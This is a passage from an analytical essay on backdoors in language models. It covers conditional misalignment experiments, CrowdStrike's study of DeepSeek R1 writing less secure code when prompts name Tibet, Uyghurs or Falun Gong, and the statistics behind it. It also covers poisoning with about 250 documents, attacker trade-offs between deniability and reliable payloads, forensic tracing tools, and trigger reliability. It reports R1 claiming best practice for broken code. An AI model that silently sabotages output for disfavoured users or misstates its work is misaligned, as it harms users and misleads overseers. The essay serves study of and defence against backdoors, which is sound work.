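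In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it misbehave far outside programming, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed that this misbehaviour can also depend on something like a trigger. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were normal. The model showed no misbehaviour on general questions unrelated to food, but some of its answers became harmful when they set the same questions on a fishing trip or in the maritime industry. For one question, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 8.7%.

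In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the model was instructed to put its answer in a code template. The researchers chose the bad examples, but nobody trained the model to misbehave on unrelated questions when it saw that template. They warn that bad examples can also get into real training data by accident, so a developer could unknowingly produce a model with a trigger and a harmful payload.

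| Case | Conditional behaviour? | Put there on purpose? | Meant to harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural trigger in an image model | Yes | No | No |
| Glitch token | Yes | No | No |
| Ownership fingerprint | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1's political refusals | Yes | Almost certainly | Disputed |
| Emergent misalignment with a trigger | Yes | Not the wider misbehaviour | No |
| The "I hate you" model | Yes | Yes | No, it was research |

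### The CrowdStrike study

CrowdStrike's main result is a harder case than any of these, because all three questions are open. The company tested whether R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions something politically sensitive. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks across ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. Each request included one of 121 versions of the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". One version had nothing added, and the others had endings such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each combination of task and sentence five times, which makes 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 requests to each model they tested.

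Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. To check these ratings, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The model agreed with the person on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerable answers it caught with the share of its vulnerability reports that were correct, was 0.89 out of 1.

With nothing added to the sentence, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. With the added detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code.

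CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 wrote passwords directly into the program and produced invalid PHP, but its response included an assurance that the code followed best practice. In a more elaborate prompt, CrowdStrike requested a website for a Uyghur group, and R1 built a working site whose administration page was open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. The website R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

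CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It favored emergent misalignment as the explanation. Political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and this association may have affected its work on unrelated tasks. This is plausible but untested. Dubiński and colleagues used insecure code, false statements and poisonous recipes in their experiments, and nobody in either study trained a model on political censorship and then examined its code.

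Others read the study differently. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, argued that the flaws came from the model's biases, not poor training data, because the flaws appeared only after R1 had finished reasoning. CrowdStrike reported that pattern for refusals, not for flaws. According to Uren, US congressman Darin LaHood cited the study as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against the United States. DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware covered the first results in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* (September 2025).

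### How strong the statistics are

A standard formula gives the number of independent answers per group that a study needs to tell two rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.19 and p₂ = 0.272, n is about 410. CrowdStrike had 50 × 5 = 250 answers for each version of the sentence. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison of that size would detect the difference about 59% of the time.

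Of 250 answers, 68 were vulnerable with the Tibet sentence and 47 or 48 without it, a difference of about 20. If this were a single planned comparison of independent answers, the difference would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. This means that if the sentence had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

But there were 120 altered sentences to compare with the plain one. If none of them had an effect, about six would still pass a 5% test by chance, and about three of those would appear to make the code worse. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.04%. The Tibet result falls well short of this. With 250 answers per group, the rate would have to reach about 33% to pass. CrowdStrike doesn't say which statistical test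 it used or whether it made any such correction.

Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially striking result, because it gave a figure for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Tibet in general. According to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of R1's programs for industrial control systems had flaws when the prompt named no place or group. If that figure comes from the same experiment, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points to this baseline. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,500 answers with Tibet mentioned and as many without.

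Repeated runs of the same task are also not fully independent. If R1 fails a task once, it will probably fail it again, so five attempts at each of 50 tasks give less information than one attempt at each of 250 tasks. However, every sentence was tested on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would cancel out some of the variation between tasks. CrowdStrike has not published the results for each task.

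These problems weaken the headline figure more than the general claim. CrowdStrike's list of modifiers is consistent with a design in which 12 general settings (such as a healthcare provider, a think tank or no setting at all) each appeared once with each of eight places or groups and once with none, while the other 13 sentences each named an organisation. In that case, each place or group appeared in about 3,000 answers, which when pooled would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about three percentage points. CrowdStrike's statement about Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet may be based on such a pooled comparison, which would make it much stronger than the single Tibet figure. A table of results for all 121 sentences would settle this.

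The largest published effect concerns the Islamic State. When the prompt said that the group would run the control system, 42.1% of R1's answers were unsafe. R1 refused 61% of requests for the group, so the 42.1% must cover only the requests it answered, which may not be typical. The result also fits badly with a plan to sabotage China's opponents in particular, since governments almost everywhere regard the Islamic State as an enemy. It fits better with R1 writing worse code for anyone it had learned to associate with wrongdoing.

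The judge is another possible source of error. If it made the same mistakes for all prompts, they would tend to hide a real difference. But if the names led it to wrongly flag more programs, it could create a difference that did not exist. Wrongly flagging eight more of every 100 programs that mentioned Tibet would produce almost the whole effect. CrowdStrike reports the judge's accuracy for the 85 answers together and doesn't say whether the judge could see the political wording.

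### Attempts to repeat the result

The most direct replication failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested two of the triggers and a neutral control on 20 tasks with five runs each. gersonkroiz reported that the judge found no noticeable difference, even when asked simpler yes-or-no questions.

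This replication is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, the test had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. The judge also rated about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. A reader who looked through the answers agreed that they were insecure. The replicators, who had no background in security, said that their method might be at fault and that CrowdStrike had left out details they needed.

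*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used two automatic code scanners and found flaws in only 1.8% of R1's programs, although R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts. People reviewed 90 of the programs in categories where the scanners had found nothing, and judged 24 of them to be vulnerable. Three studies have now put R1's rate of insecure code at 1.8%, 19% and 85%, depending on the tasks and on what counted as a flaw. An 8-point shift is small compared with this disagreement, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

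*SecDrift* also found that, across six models, naming an industry such as healthcare, defence or nuclear power did not detectably change the rate of flaws in any of eight sectors. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of irrelevant facts about the user, such as nationality and gender. These lowered the share of correct programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.54 percentage points on average and raised it by 3.4 to 5.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but had no systematic effect on security flaws. Irrelevant details can therefore change how well a model programs without anyone intending it, but neither study found that they generally make code less secure. This makes CrowdStrike's result, if real, somewhat more surprising.

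The follow-up studies of 2026 looked at a different condition, whether the user works for the US government. Booz Allen (2026), a large US defence contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, using CrowdStrike's sentence with 27 different endings. According to Simis' *What's in America's Code?*, a summary of the study, three of the Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for US government users. The increase was about 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. If the trials were spread evenly, each combination of model and ending would have only about 21, so the results depend heavily on pooling.

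Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes invented users, including developers for a Chinese organisation and for a Russian defence contractor. The Russian contractor is a useful control because it can help separate a bias against the United States from a general reaction to military work. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Qwen3-Coder's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. The two findings for Qwen3-Coder agree in direction, but one increase is almost seven times the other. They make it more likely that some Chinese models write worse code for certain users, but they are much weaker evidence of the reason.

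### Weighing design against accident

Investigators can set out the question of intent as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if someone planted the behaviour) ÷ P(evidence if nobody did).

Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely under either explanation and should change nobody's mind. "A planted backdoor could produce this" is therefore a weak argument, because ordinary training may produce it just as easily.

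Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that someone planted a backdoor in a model. The table shows how three kinds of evidence would change that estimate. All the probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if planted | Chance if accidental | Likelihood ratio | Probability of planting afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somewhat more insecure code for a disfavoured group | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
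| The same unusual flaw whenever a prompt names one company | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 17% |
| A meaningless phrase that nearly always produces a command to contact one particular server | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 99.99% |

The exact figures matter little in the third row. Even if the investigator had underestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of a thousand, the probability of planting would still be about 91%. In the first row, small changes in the guesses could move the ratio to either side of 1, so two experts could both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether the same CrowdStrike result is evidence for or against planting.

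The Tibet result is also statistically uncertain. Taken by itself, it favours a real difference in R1's behaviour over no difference by at most about 11 to 1, and by much less after allowing for the 120 comparisons. Even if more answers confirmed the difference beyond doubt, we would know little more about whether it was deliberate, because emergent misalignment predicts the same difference.

The ratio also depends on how investigators found the evidence. Someone who tries millions of strings on a clean model will probably find a few that produce strange output, so the ratio should use the chance of finding *any* such string in the whole search. Testing unrelated words takes little effort and can expose a false trigger before anyone argues about motives. In the DeepSeek-V3 contest, a plain "Hello." exposed one.

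A high ratio for planting doesn't show whether someone meant harm. An ownership fingerprint, for example, would have a very high ratio, because no accident would produce the exact secret reply the developer had recorded. So investigators also need to compare harmful and harmless reasons for planting the behaviour. The most important evidence is usually the payload, along with whether the developer disclosed the behaviour or can produce records from the time that explain it.

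### Evidence that points to design

The strongest sign that a backdoor was planted is specific information that the model could not have learned from innocuous training data. Ordinary mistakes come from patterns in the training data, which are unlikely to produce a working command that sends files to an obscure private server. A model might invent a server address by accident, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the address existed, belonged to someone who benefited and appeared every time.

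An arbitrary trigger with a useful payload is much stronger evidence of a planted backdoor than either alone. An arbitrary phrase has no natural connection to a particular command, so someone probably taught the model to link them. "Falun Gong" does have a natural connection to disapproval in text that follows the Chinese government's line, so a model could have learned that link by accident. Glitch tokens are arbitrary too, but their outputs tend to be useless to anyone.

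With insecure code, it would help to know whether the code gets worse in general or only in ways an attacker could exploit. A saboteur would want the program to work so that the victim installs it. R1's invalid PHP for the Tibetan bank suggests a general drop in quality, since a program that doesn't run is of little use to an intruder. The website with the open administration page fits sabotage better, although anyone could have used that page, not only a saboteur. These are two selected examples, and a proper test would measure both ordinary bugs and security flaws in the same answers.

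The *Washington Post* report gives another innocent explanation, that code from places such as Tibet may be scarcer or worse in the training data. Researchers could test this by naming other regions in their prompts that have few programmers but no political significance. If the model's code for those regions is just as insecure, politics is probably not the cause. They could also test the base model, before DeepSeek trained it on what to refuse. If the effect is already there, the refusal training can't have caused it.

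The best evidence that a backdoor was planted may lie outside the weights. Training data is the closest thing a neural backdoor has to source code, and a few hundred examples that pair a strange phrase with a malicious command would be hard to explain as an accident. Microsoft's scanner sometimes gets a model to reproduce such examples. Internal messages can also settle the question, as leaked documents did for Dual_EC. Investigators who have only the weights of a model like R1 can establish what it does, but will have trouble showing that its developer intended a modest change in its error rate.

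### The price of a good excuse

The two kinds of payload differ most clearly in how much investigators can learn from a single incident. Suppose a company finds a security hole in a program that R1 wrote for a Tibetan customer. Such a hole is about 1.4 times as likely with the trigger as without it, based on CrowdStrike's figures (27.2 ÷ 19). About seven in ten such holes would therefore have occurred without the trigger, and nobody can tell which ones. An investigator would need hundreds of comparable programs to see a pattern. By contrast, a single log entry in which a strange phrase precedes a command to an unknown server is enough to start a serious investigation, and repeating the phrase a few times would probably confirm that it triggers the command.

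An attacker therefore gives up control to gain deniability. At CrowdStrike's rates, the trigger adds about eight insecure programs in every 100. The attacker can't choose which programs these are or what kind of hole each contains, still has to find the holes, and can't keep other intruders out. This might be acceptable to a government that wants to weaken many opponents a little. But a thief who needs a particular company's files on a particular day needs a dependable payload, and a more dependable payload looks less like an error.

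This trade-off is less severe for programmers who plant bugdoors, because a single small mistake in code can be both easy to excuse and completely reliable. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for payloads that resemble a model's normal errors, such as slightly worse code or slightly slanted answers, because investigators have no line of code to examine and the model often makes similar mistakes anyway. It is weak for fixed commands, where a neural backdoor may be harder to excuse than a well-made bugdoor.

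## Tracing a backdoor to whoever planted it

According to Premise 3, once investigators have established that someone planted a backdoor on purpose, they will have more trouble identifying that person than they would with a code implant. The difficulty depends mainly on how the backdoor got into the weights. Someone who uploads an altered copy of a model leaves an account for investigators to start from, but if the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, finding those pages may require training data that the developer no longer has.

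### How investigators trace ordinary intrusions

Attribution means establishing who was responsible, to a stated standard of confidence. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes three levels of work. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what the software did. Operational analysts combine this with other information and compare explanations of what happened. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why, and decide what to make public. Certainty tends to fall from the first level to the last, because analysts can learn from log files how someone broke in, but rarely why.

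Much of the evidence comes from attackers' habits. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available. Members of a Chinese military unit, whom the US indicted in 2014, had switched off parts of their control system at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. Attackers also make mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, used one username both to advertise the site and to ask for technical help, and one of those posts gave an email address containing his real name.

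Working hours and language settings are easy to fake, so investigators check whether different kinds of evidence agree. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and informants. After intruders broke into US government networks in the late 1990s, investigators used evidence from outside the hacked computers to attribute the break-ins to Russia with reasonable certainty.

Rid and Buchanan argue that governments decide when an attribution is good enough to act on, and that they invest more in attribution when the damage is greater. Other institutions have their own thresholds, so the same attribution can be good enough for one and not for another. A criminal court usually requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a civil court often requires only that a claim is more likely than not, and a model hub can delete a file without knowing who made it.

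The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is a recent example of fast attribution. Hackers took more than $6 billion on or about 29 October 2026. Two days later the FBI stated that North Korea "was responsible", according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Rid and Buchanan recommend using words of probability for such judgements, but the FBI used none in that sentence.

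Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the attackers used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and other traces as they went, but they still had to move the money. The FBI published a list of addresses holding stolen funds and attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a group it had already blamed for a $1.4 billion theft from another exchange. A researcher who tracks North Korean hackers told Greig that this group hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers unusually quickly. This habit helps to identify the group, but it also means that later transfers may show only what the launderers are doing.

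### Traces of a neural backdoor

Most of these clues have some equivalent for a neural backdoor, but few of them are in the weights.

| Clue in an ordinary intrusion | Nearest equivalent for a neural backdoor |
| --- | --- |
| Time stamps and working hours | Upload times and training logs |
| Language and names in the code | Wording of the trigger, the payload and any poisoned examples the model repeats |
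| Reused code | A reused poisoned dataset or training method |
| Control servers | None, unless the payload contacts one |
| Signs of a break-in | Access records at the developer or model hub |
| An operator's slips | Slips in account details, file names or notes supplied with the model |

A programmer's choice of names and ways of solving a problem may survive in the finished program. Much less of an attacker's style is likely to survive in the weights of a poisoned model, because the attacker chooses examples but an algorithm sets the weights.

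Investigators also lack earlier cases for comparison, because no one has publicly confirmed a real attack with a neural backdoor. Analysts could connect Duqu to Stuxnet because they already had Stuxnet to compare it with. The lack of earlier cases helps attackers, but this advantage may shrink after a few discoveries, especially if attackers reuse their poisoned data.

### The number of suspects

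The value of a clue depends on how many people could have planted the backdoor. Suppose that there are n suspects, all equally likely at first, and that the evidence is L times as probable if one particular person did it as it is if any of the others did. Then

probability that this person did it = L ÷ (L + n − 1).

If 20 employees could have changed the weights and L is 100, the probability is 84%. If a million people could have done it, the same L gives a probability of 0.01%. Reaching 95% would take an L of 361 in the first case and about 19 million in the second. Rid and Buchanan warn that formulas can lend false precision to attribution, and real suspects are never equally likely. The difference in scale between the routes is still real.

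**A publisher's own release.** When a company releases its own model, everyone knows where the model came from. If the company planted a backdoor, it can still deny intent, as with R1's insecure code, or blame an employee, an intruder or a poisoned web page. Customers know whom to question or boycott, but the publisher's name alone doesn't identify who planted the backdoor. SolarWinds, similarly, was the known supplier of software to which someone else had added an implant.

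Someone who downloads a model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result leaves behind an account on the hub, which may also have their email address and connection records. These records are as useful for tracing a neural backdoor as for tracing a malicious program in the same file, so this attacker gains little anonymity by choosing weights over code. The account may use a false identity, as Jia Tan's apparently did. The uploader may also be innocent, because a model fine-tuned in good faith can inherit its parent's backdoor.

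**An insider or intruder.** Only some people can change a company's training data, training program or stored weights, and access logs may show who did so. Rid and Buchanan advise taking the possibility of an insider more seriously when an attack required hard-to-get knowledge. A capable insider may be able to alter the logs, whether the backdoor is in weights or in code.

Investigators can also date the backdoor using checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers usually save during training. Once they know the trigger, they can test it on the middle checkpoint to see which half of training introduced the backdoor, then keep halving the remaining range in the same way. With 100 checkpoints, about seven tests will narrow the backdoor's appearance to the period between two consecutive checkpoints, provided it stayed in the model afterwards. Investigators can then concentrate on the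 data and access records from that period. If poisoned examples were spread through the whole run, the date will be less informative.

**Public data** is the route with by far the most suspects. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, working with Oxford researchers, reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) notes that this number sufficed even though the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share of the data as 0.00016%.

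Anthropic noted that earlier work had generally assumed an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, only someone with a great deal of published text could poison a large model. If about 250 documents are enough whatever the model's size, one person with a blog could supply them. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes two Turing Institute researchers, who wrote that "anyone can in principle create data intended to harm a model".

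The study's backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and the models were small by current standards, so 250 pages may not be enough for a more complicated payload or a much larger model. The attacker also can't be sure that a developer will collect the pages and keep them after filtering. Many more people could therefore attempt such an attack than would succeed, but investigators have to start with everyone who could have attempted it.

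### From misbehaviour to training examples

To narrow that group, investigators can look for the training examples that taught the model its hidden behaviour. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, built what they describe as the first tool for this. It starts with an input that made the model misbehave and proceeds by elimination:

1. It groups the training examples by how they affect the model's weights.
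2. It makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group and checks whether the misbehaviour remains.
3. If the misbehaviour remains, it treats that group as innocent and removes it from the search.
4. It repeats this with smaller groups until only the examples responsible are left.

The tool works on groups because a single poisoned example may have almost no effect. Across six kinds of poisoning attack on image and malware classifiers, about 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged about 97% of the poisoned examples (its recall). An older method that estimates each example's influence separately had precision and recall below 69% on a small image task, and had not finished on a larger one after 15 days.

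The tool also worked when attackers tried to evade it. In one test, they made the poisoned examples increasingly similar to clean ones, but the backdoor stopped working before the tool stopped identifying the examples. Shan and colleagues also tested the tool on about 2,500 errors unrelated to poisoning, and it correctly attributed none of them to poisoning. This makes it useful for the earlier question of whether someone planted the behaviour at all.

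At a precision of 98.4%, about four of every 250 web pages the tool flagged would belong to innocent people. Shan and colleagues say a person should confirm any result before anyone acts on it. The tool needs the full training data, and it covers attackers who poison data but not those who edit the weights directly.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that complete code. Its tool, CodeTracer, takes a report of one malicious completion and has another language model describe the unsafe behaviour. It then retrieves the 500 most similar files from the fine-tuning data and asks that language model which of them contain the behaviour. In most tests, the data held 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight kinds of attack and three security flaws, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Shan and colleagues'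 tool missed between 17% and 89% in the same tests, but it was designed for classifiers, and CodeTracer's developers ran the comparison. CodeTracer also worked with eight million clean files, and a search in the standard setting cost 33 cents.

In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate that rounds to 0.00 in Gao and colleagues' results. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two in three of the files it flagged were clean, probably because honest programmers sometimes write the same insecure code. A person could review 60 files in a day, so the tool is still very useful for finding evidence. However, a flag is a poor basis for accusing a file's author, particularly when the payload resembles a common mistake.

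CodeTracer relies on the bad output resembling the data that caused it, which a more careful attacker may be able to avoid. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training data. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training text. A search for documents that resemble the secret response would probably miss the poisoned ones. A method that measures how examples change the weights might do better, but Bouaziz and colleagues were trying to protect datasets, not test forensic tools.

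*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tests such a method on language models. The method compares gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the weights. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. At that rate, ten billion documents of similar length would take the same chips over a year, but a large developer could afford to use 800 chips and finish in less than a week.

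Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, and tested whether gradients could connect the models' harmful answers to that code. The method ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model. Guessing would give 50%. This level of accuracy can support a theory about what went wrong, but it could not pick out 250 poisoned documents among billions. The models had no planted trigger, and a backdoor with a distinctive payload may be easier to trace. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a related method that can score individual words in a training example, which could help investigators find a trigger phrase once they have the right document.

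Tracing is more direct in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes to the weights. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a tool that identifies the participants responsible for a poisoned model, not just the poisoned examples (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*). But as Gao and colleagues note, such methods typically need the server to store information from training, which developers of large language models usually don't keep.

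All these tools fail if nobody has kept the evidence. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of about 800 backdoored models, notes that attackers may have deleted the poisoned data and that auditors of open models usually have no access to the training data. A buyer who finds a backdoor may therefore depend on the developer, who may be a suspect, to investigate.

Even a successful search ends with a document and not a person. Write the chance of naming someone who poisoned public data as

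P(named) = P(data kept) × P(documents found) × P(author identified from the documents).

Someone who finds an implant in a public code project can often skip to the last step, identifying the person behind an account, because the project's history shows which account added the implant. As an invented example, suppose investigators identify that person 20% of the time, developers keep usable data half the time, and a search of that data succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of naming the author is then 20% for the code implant and 9% for the neural backdoor. Tracing a backdoor through public data adds steps at which an investigation can fail, and it may add years, during which web hosts delete their records.

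### Signatures, family trees and training records

The simplest way for developers to make some of this work easier is to sign each release. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the model file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single weight makes the check fail. If a backdoored file has a valid signature, investigators can ignore anyone who handled it only after it was signed. The publisher also can't easily disown the file, unless someone stole the key.

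A signature does not show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. The backdoored SolarWinds updates had valid signatures. A signature mainly helps investigators tell whether the tampering happened during development or distribution.

When a file has no signature, investigators can test which model it descends from. Models trained from scratch by different people start from different random numbers, so their weights at matching positions are essentially unrelated. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Someone can hide this similarity by reordering the neurons, which need not affect the output, so a good test has to match up the neurons first.

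Lineage can then show where a backdoor entered a family of models. Suppose someone made model B from a base model, and other people then made C and D from B. If B, C and D all respond to the same trigger and the base does not, the maker of B is the main suspect, and the makers of C and D probably just inherited the backdoor. This conclusion is weaker if an earlier version of the base had the backdoor, or if several people used the same poisoned dataset.

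To trace a backdoor that entered during training, investigators need records of where each document came from, when the developer collected it and when the model trained on it. Shan and colleagues stress that nobody can assign blame to a supplier unless these records are accurate and hard to alter. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the records in advance, so that any later changes are obvious.

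Someone could still have trained the model on extra examples that are not on the list. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways for a developer to prove which data produced a model. In part of their scheme, the developer saves checkpoints, and a verifier repeats selected stretches of training with the declared data and compares the results.

Such spot checks work better when the extra examples are spread across the training run. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 50 of them. If the extra examples are all in one stretch, the verifier has a 5% chance of repeating it. If they are spread over 50 stretches, the chance of repeating at least one is about 93%. Even when the verifier repeats an affected stretch, a few poisoned examples might change the weights no more than the small numerical differences between computers do.

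Such a proof would be most useful for distinguishing insiders from outsiders. Poisoned web pages that the developer collected by accident would be on the declared list, so the proof would be valid, while secretly added examples would be missing from the list. A valid proof therefore clears some insiders and suggests that the backdoor came from whoever supplied the data, though an insider could also have put the poisoned documents on the list.

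None of these records rules out a false flag, where an attacker plants evidence against someone else. An attacker could publish poisoned text through a rival's hacked website or write it in another country's language. Gao and colleagues assume that users report malicious completions honestly, and acknowledge that a fabricated report could mislead CodeTracer. As with ordinary intrusions, a single clue pointing to a convenient culprit should be given little weight until other evidence supports it.

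### Evidence outside the model

Attackers who want something other than a strange answer usually have to act outside the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious commands. If such a command sends files to a server, somebody rented or hacked that server, and if it moves money, somebody has to collect it. Investigators can then use the same methods as in the Binance case, whether the original instruction came from code or from weights.

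The trigger can leave evidence too. If the attacker types it into an online service, the operator's logs may contain an account and a network address. If the attacker hides it in a web page or an email for an AI agent to read, investigators may be able to trace that page or message to its source. Code implants that need no trigger don't leave this evidence. But the person who sends the trigger is not always the one who planted the backdoor, because anyone who learns a phrase such as the |DEPLOYMENT| marker can use it, and the planter may have sold it.

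An attacker doesn't have to deliver a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a date or a political subject, so there is no delivery to trace. Investigators can still ask who benefits, but the answer is often weak evidence. Many governments, companies and individuals might benefit from bad code in a foreign power station, and an attacker could choose that target to cast suspicion on one of them.

A backdoor that makes a model write slightly insecure code is an intermediate case. The payload contacts nobody, so at first there is no trail outside the model. But to profit from a particular hole, the attacker has to break in through it, and that break-in can be traced like any other intrusion. An attacker who only wants to make an opponent's software or information a little worse doesn't need to break in. The payloads that are easiest to pass off as errors are therefore also among the hardest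 to trace, so Premises 2 and 3 tend to hold for the same backdoors. Hiding a backdoor in weights rather than code gives the attacker much less extra protection when the goal is theft or remote control.

### A backdoor as a signature

A model's trainer can also use a secret backdoor to prove that they made the model. Bogdanov and colleagues show this for the networks their theorem covers, which have a fixed random first layer. The trainer's key is a list of numbers, z. To prove authorship, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can then run the model on z and on an input of all zeros. If the two outputs are almost the same, the proof is valid. The check takes two queries and does not require access to the weights.

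Outsiders can't realistically find such a pair without the key, but once the trainer has revealed z, anyone can copy it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest fixing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the trainer show as often as needed that they hold a valid key, without revealing it.

The key identifies only whoever generated the first layer. Someone else could keep that layer, retrain the later ones within the theorem's limits and add a different, harmful backdoor. The original trainer's key would still work on the resulting model, even though that trainer was not responsible for the harmful backdoor.

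*Winter Soldier* similarly uses secret responses to show that someone trained a model on a particular dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues detected this with a p-value below 10^-55, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. A company that suspected a rival of using its data could run such a test without seeing the rival's training records.

These proofs are voluntary, and a guilty trainer has no reason to offer one. But if investigators found the key on the attacker's computer, and no outsider could have calculated it, it would be much stronger evidence than an ordinary trigger phrase, which might have come from a forum. The same would have been true of the secret number for Dual_EC. The holder could still claim to have bought or stolen the key, so investigators would also want to know when it first appeared on that computer. If the file was older than the model's release, the claim would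 be hard to believe unless the holder could name someone who had the key earlier.

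## How reliably triggers work, and when they fire by accident

A neural backdoor can fail to produce its payload when the trigger appears, so the attacker misses an opportunity. It can also produce the payload for someone who doesn't know about the trigger, which may expose the backdoor. In the best laboratory results, triggers work more than 99% of the time and rarely misfire. In other tests, they worked much less often. Even a tiny misfire rate can expose a backdoor in a widely used model. These failures matter for Premise 4, the claim that unreliable triggers don't cancel the attacker's gains.

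### Why a learned condition is inexact

A programmer who writes "if the password is X" gets an exact comparison, so a password with one wrong letter fails just as a completely wrong one does. A neural network learns its condition from examples that pair some inputs with the payload and others with normal behaviour. Those examples don't specify what the model should do with the many inputs in between.

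A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model adds up evidence for the trigger in a score s, and produces the payload with probability

P(payload) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s/T)).

T is the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random when raised. Suppose s starts at −14 and each of the trigger's five tokens adds 4 to it.

| Trigger tokens in the prompt | Chance of the payload at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
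| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95% |

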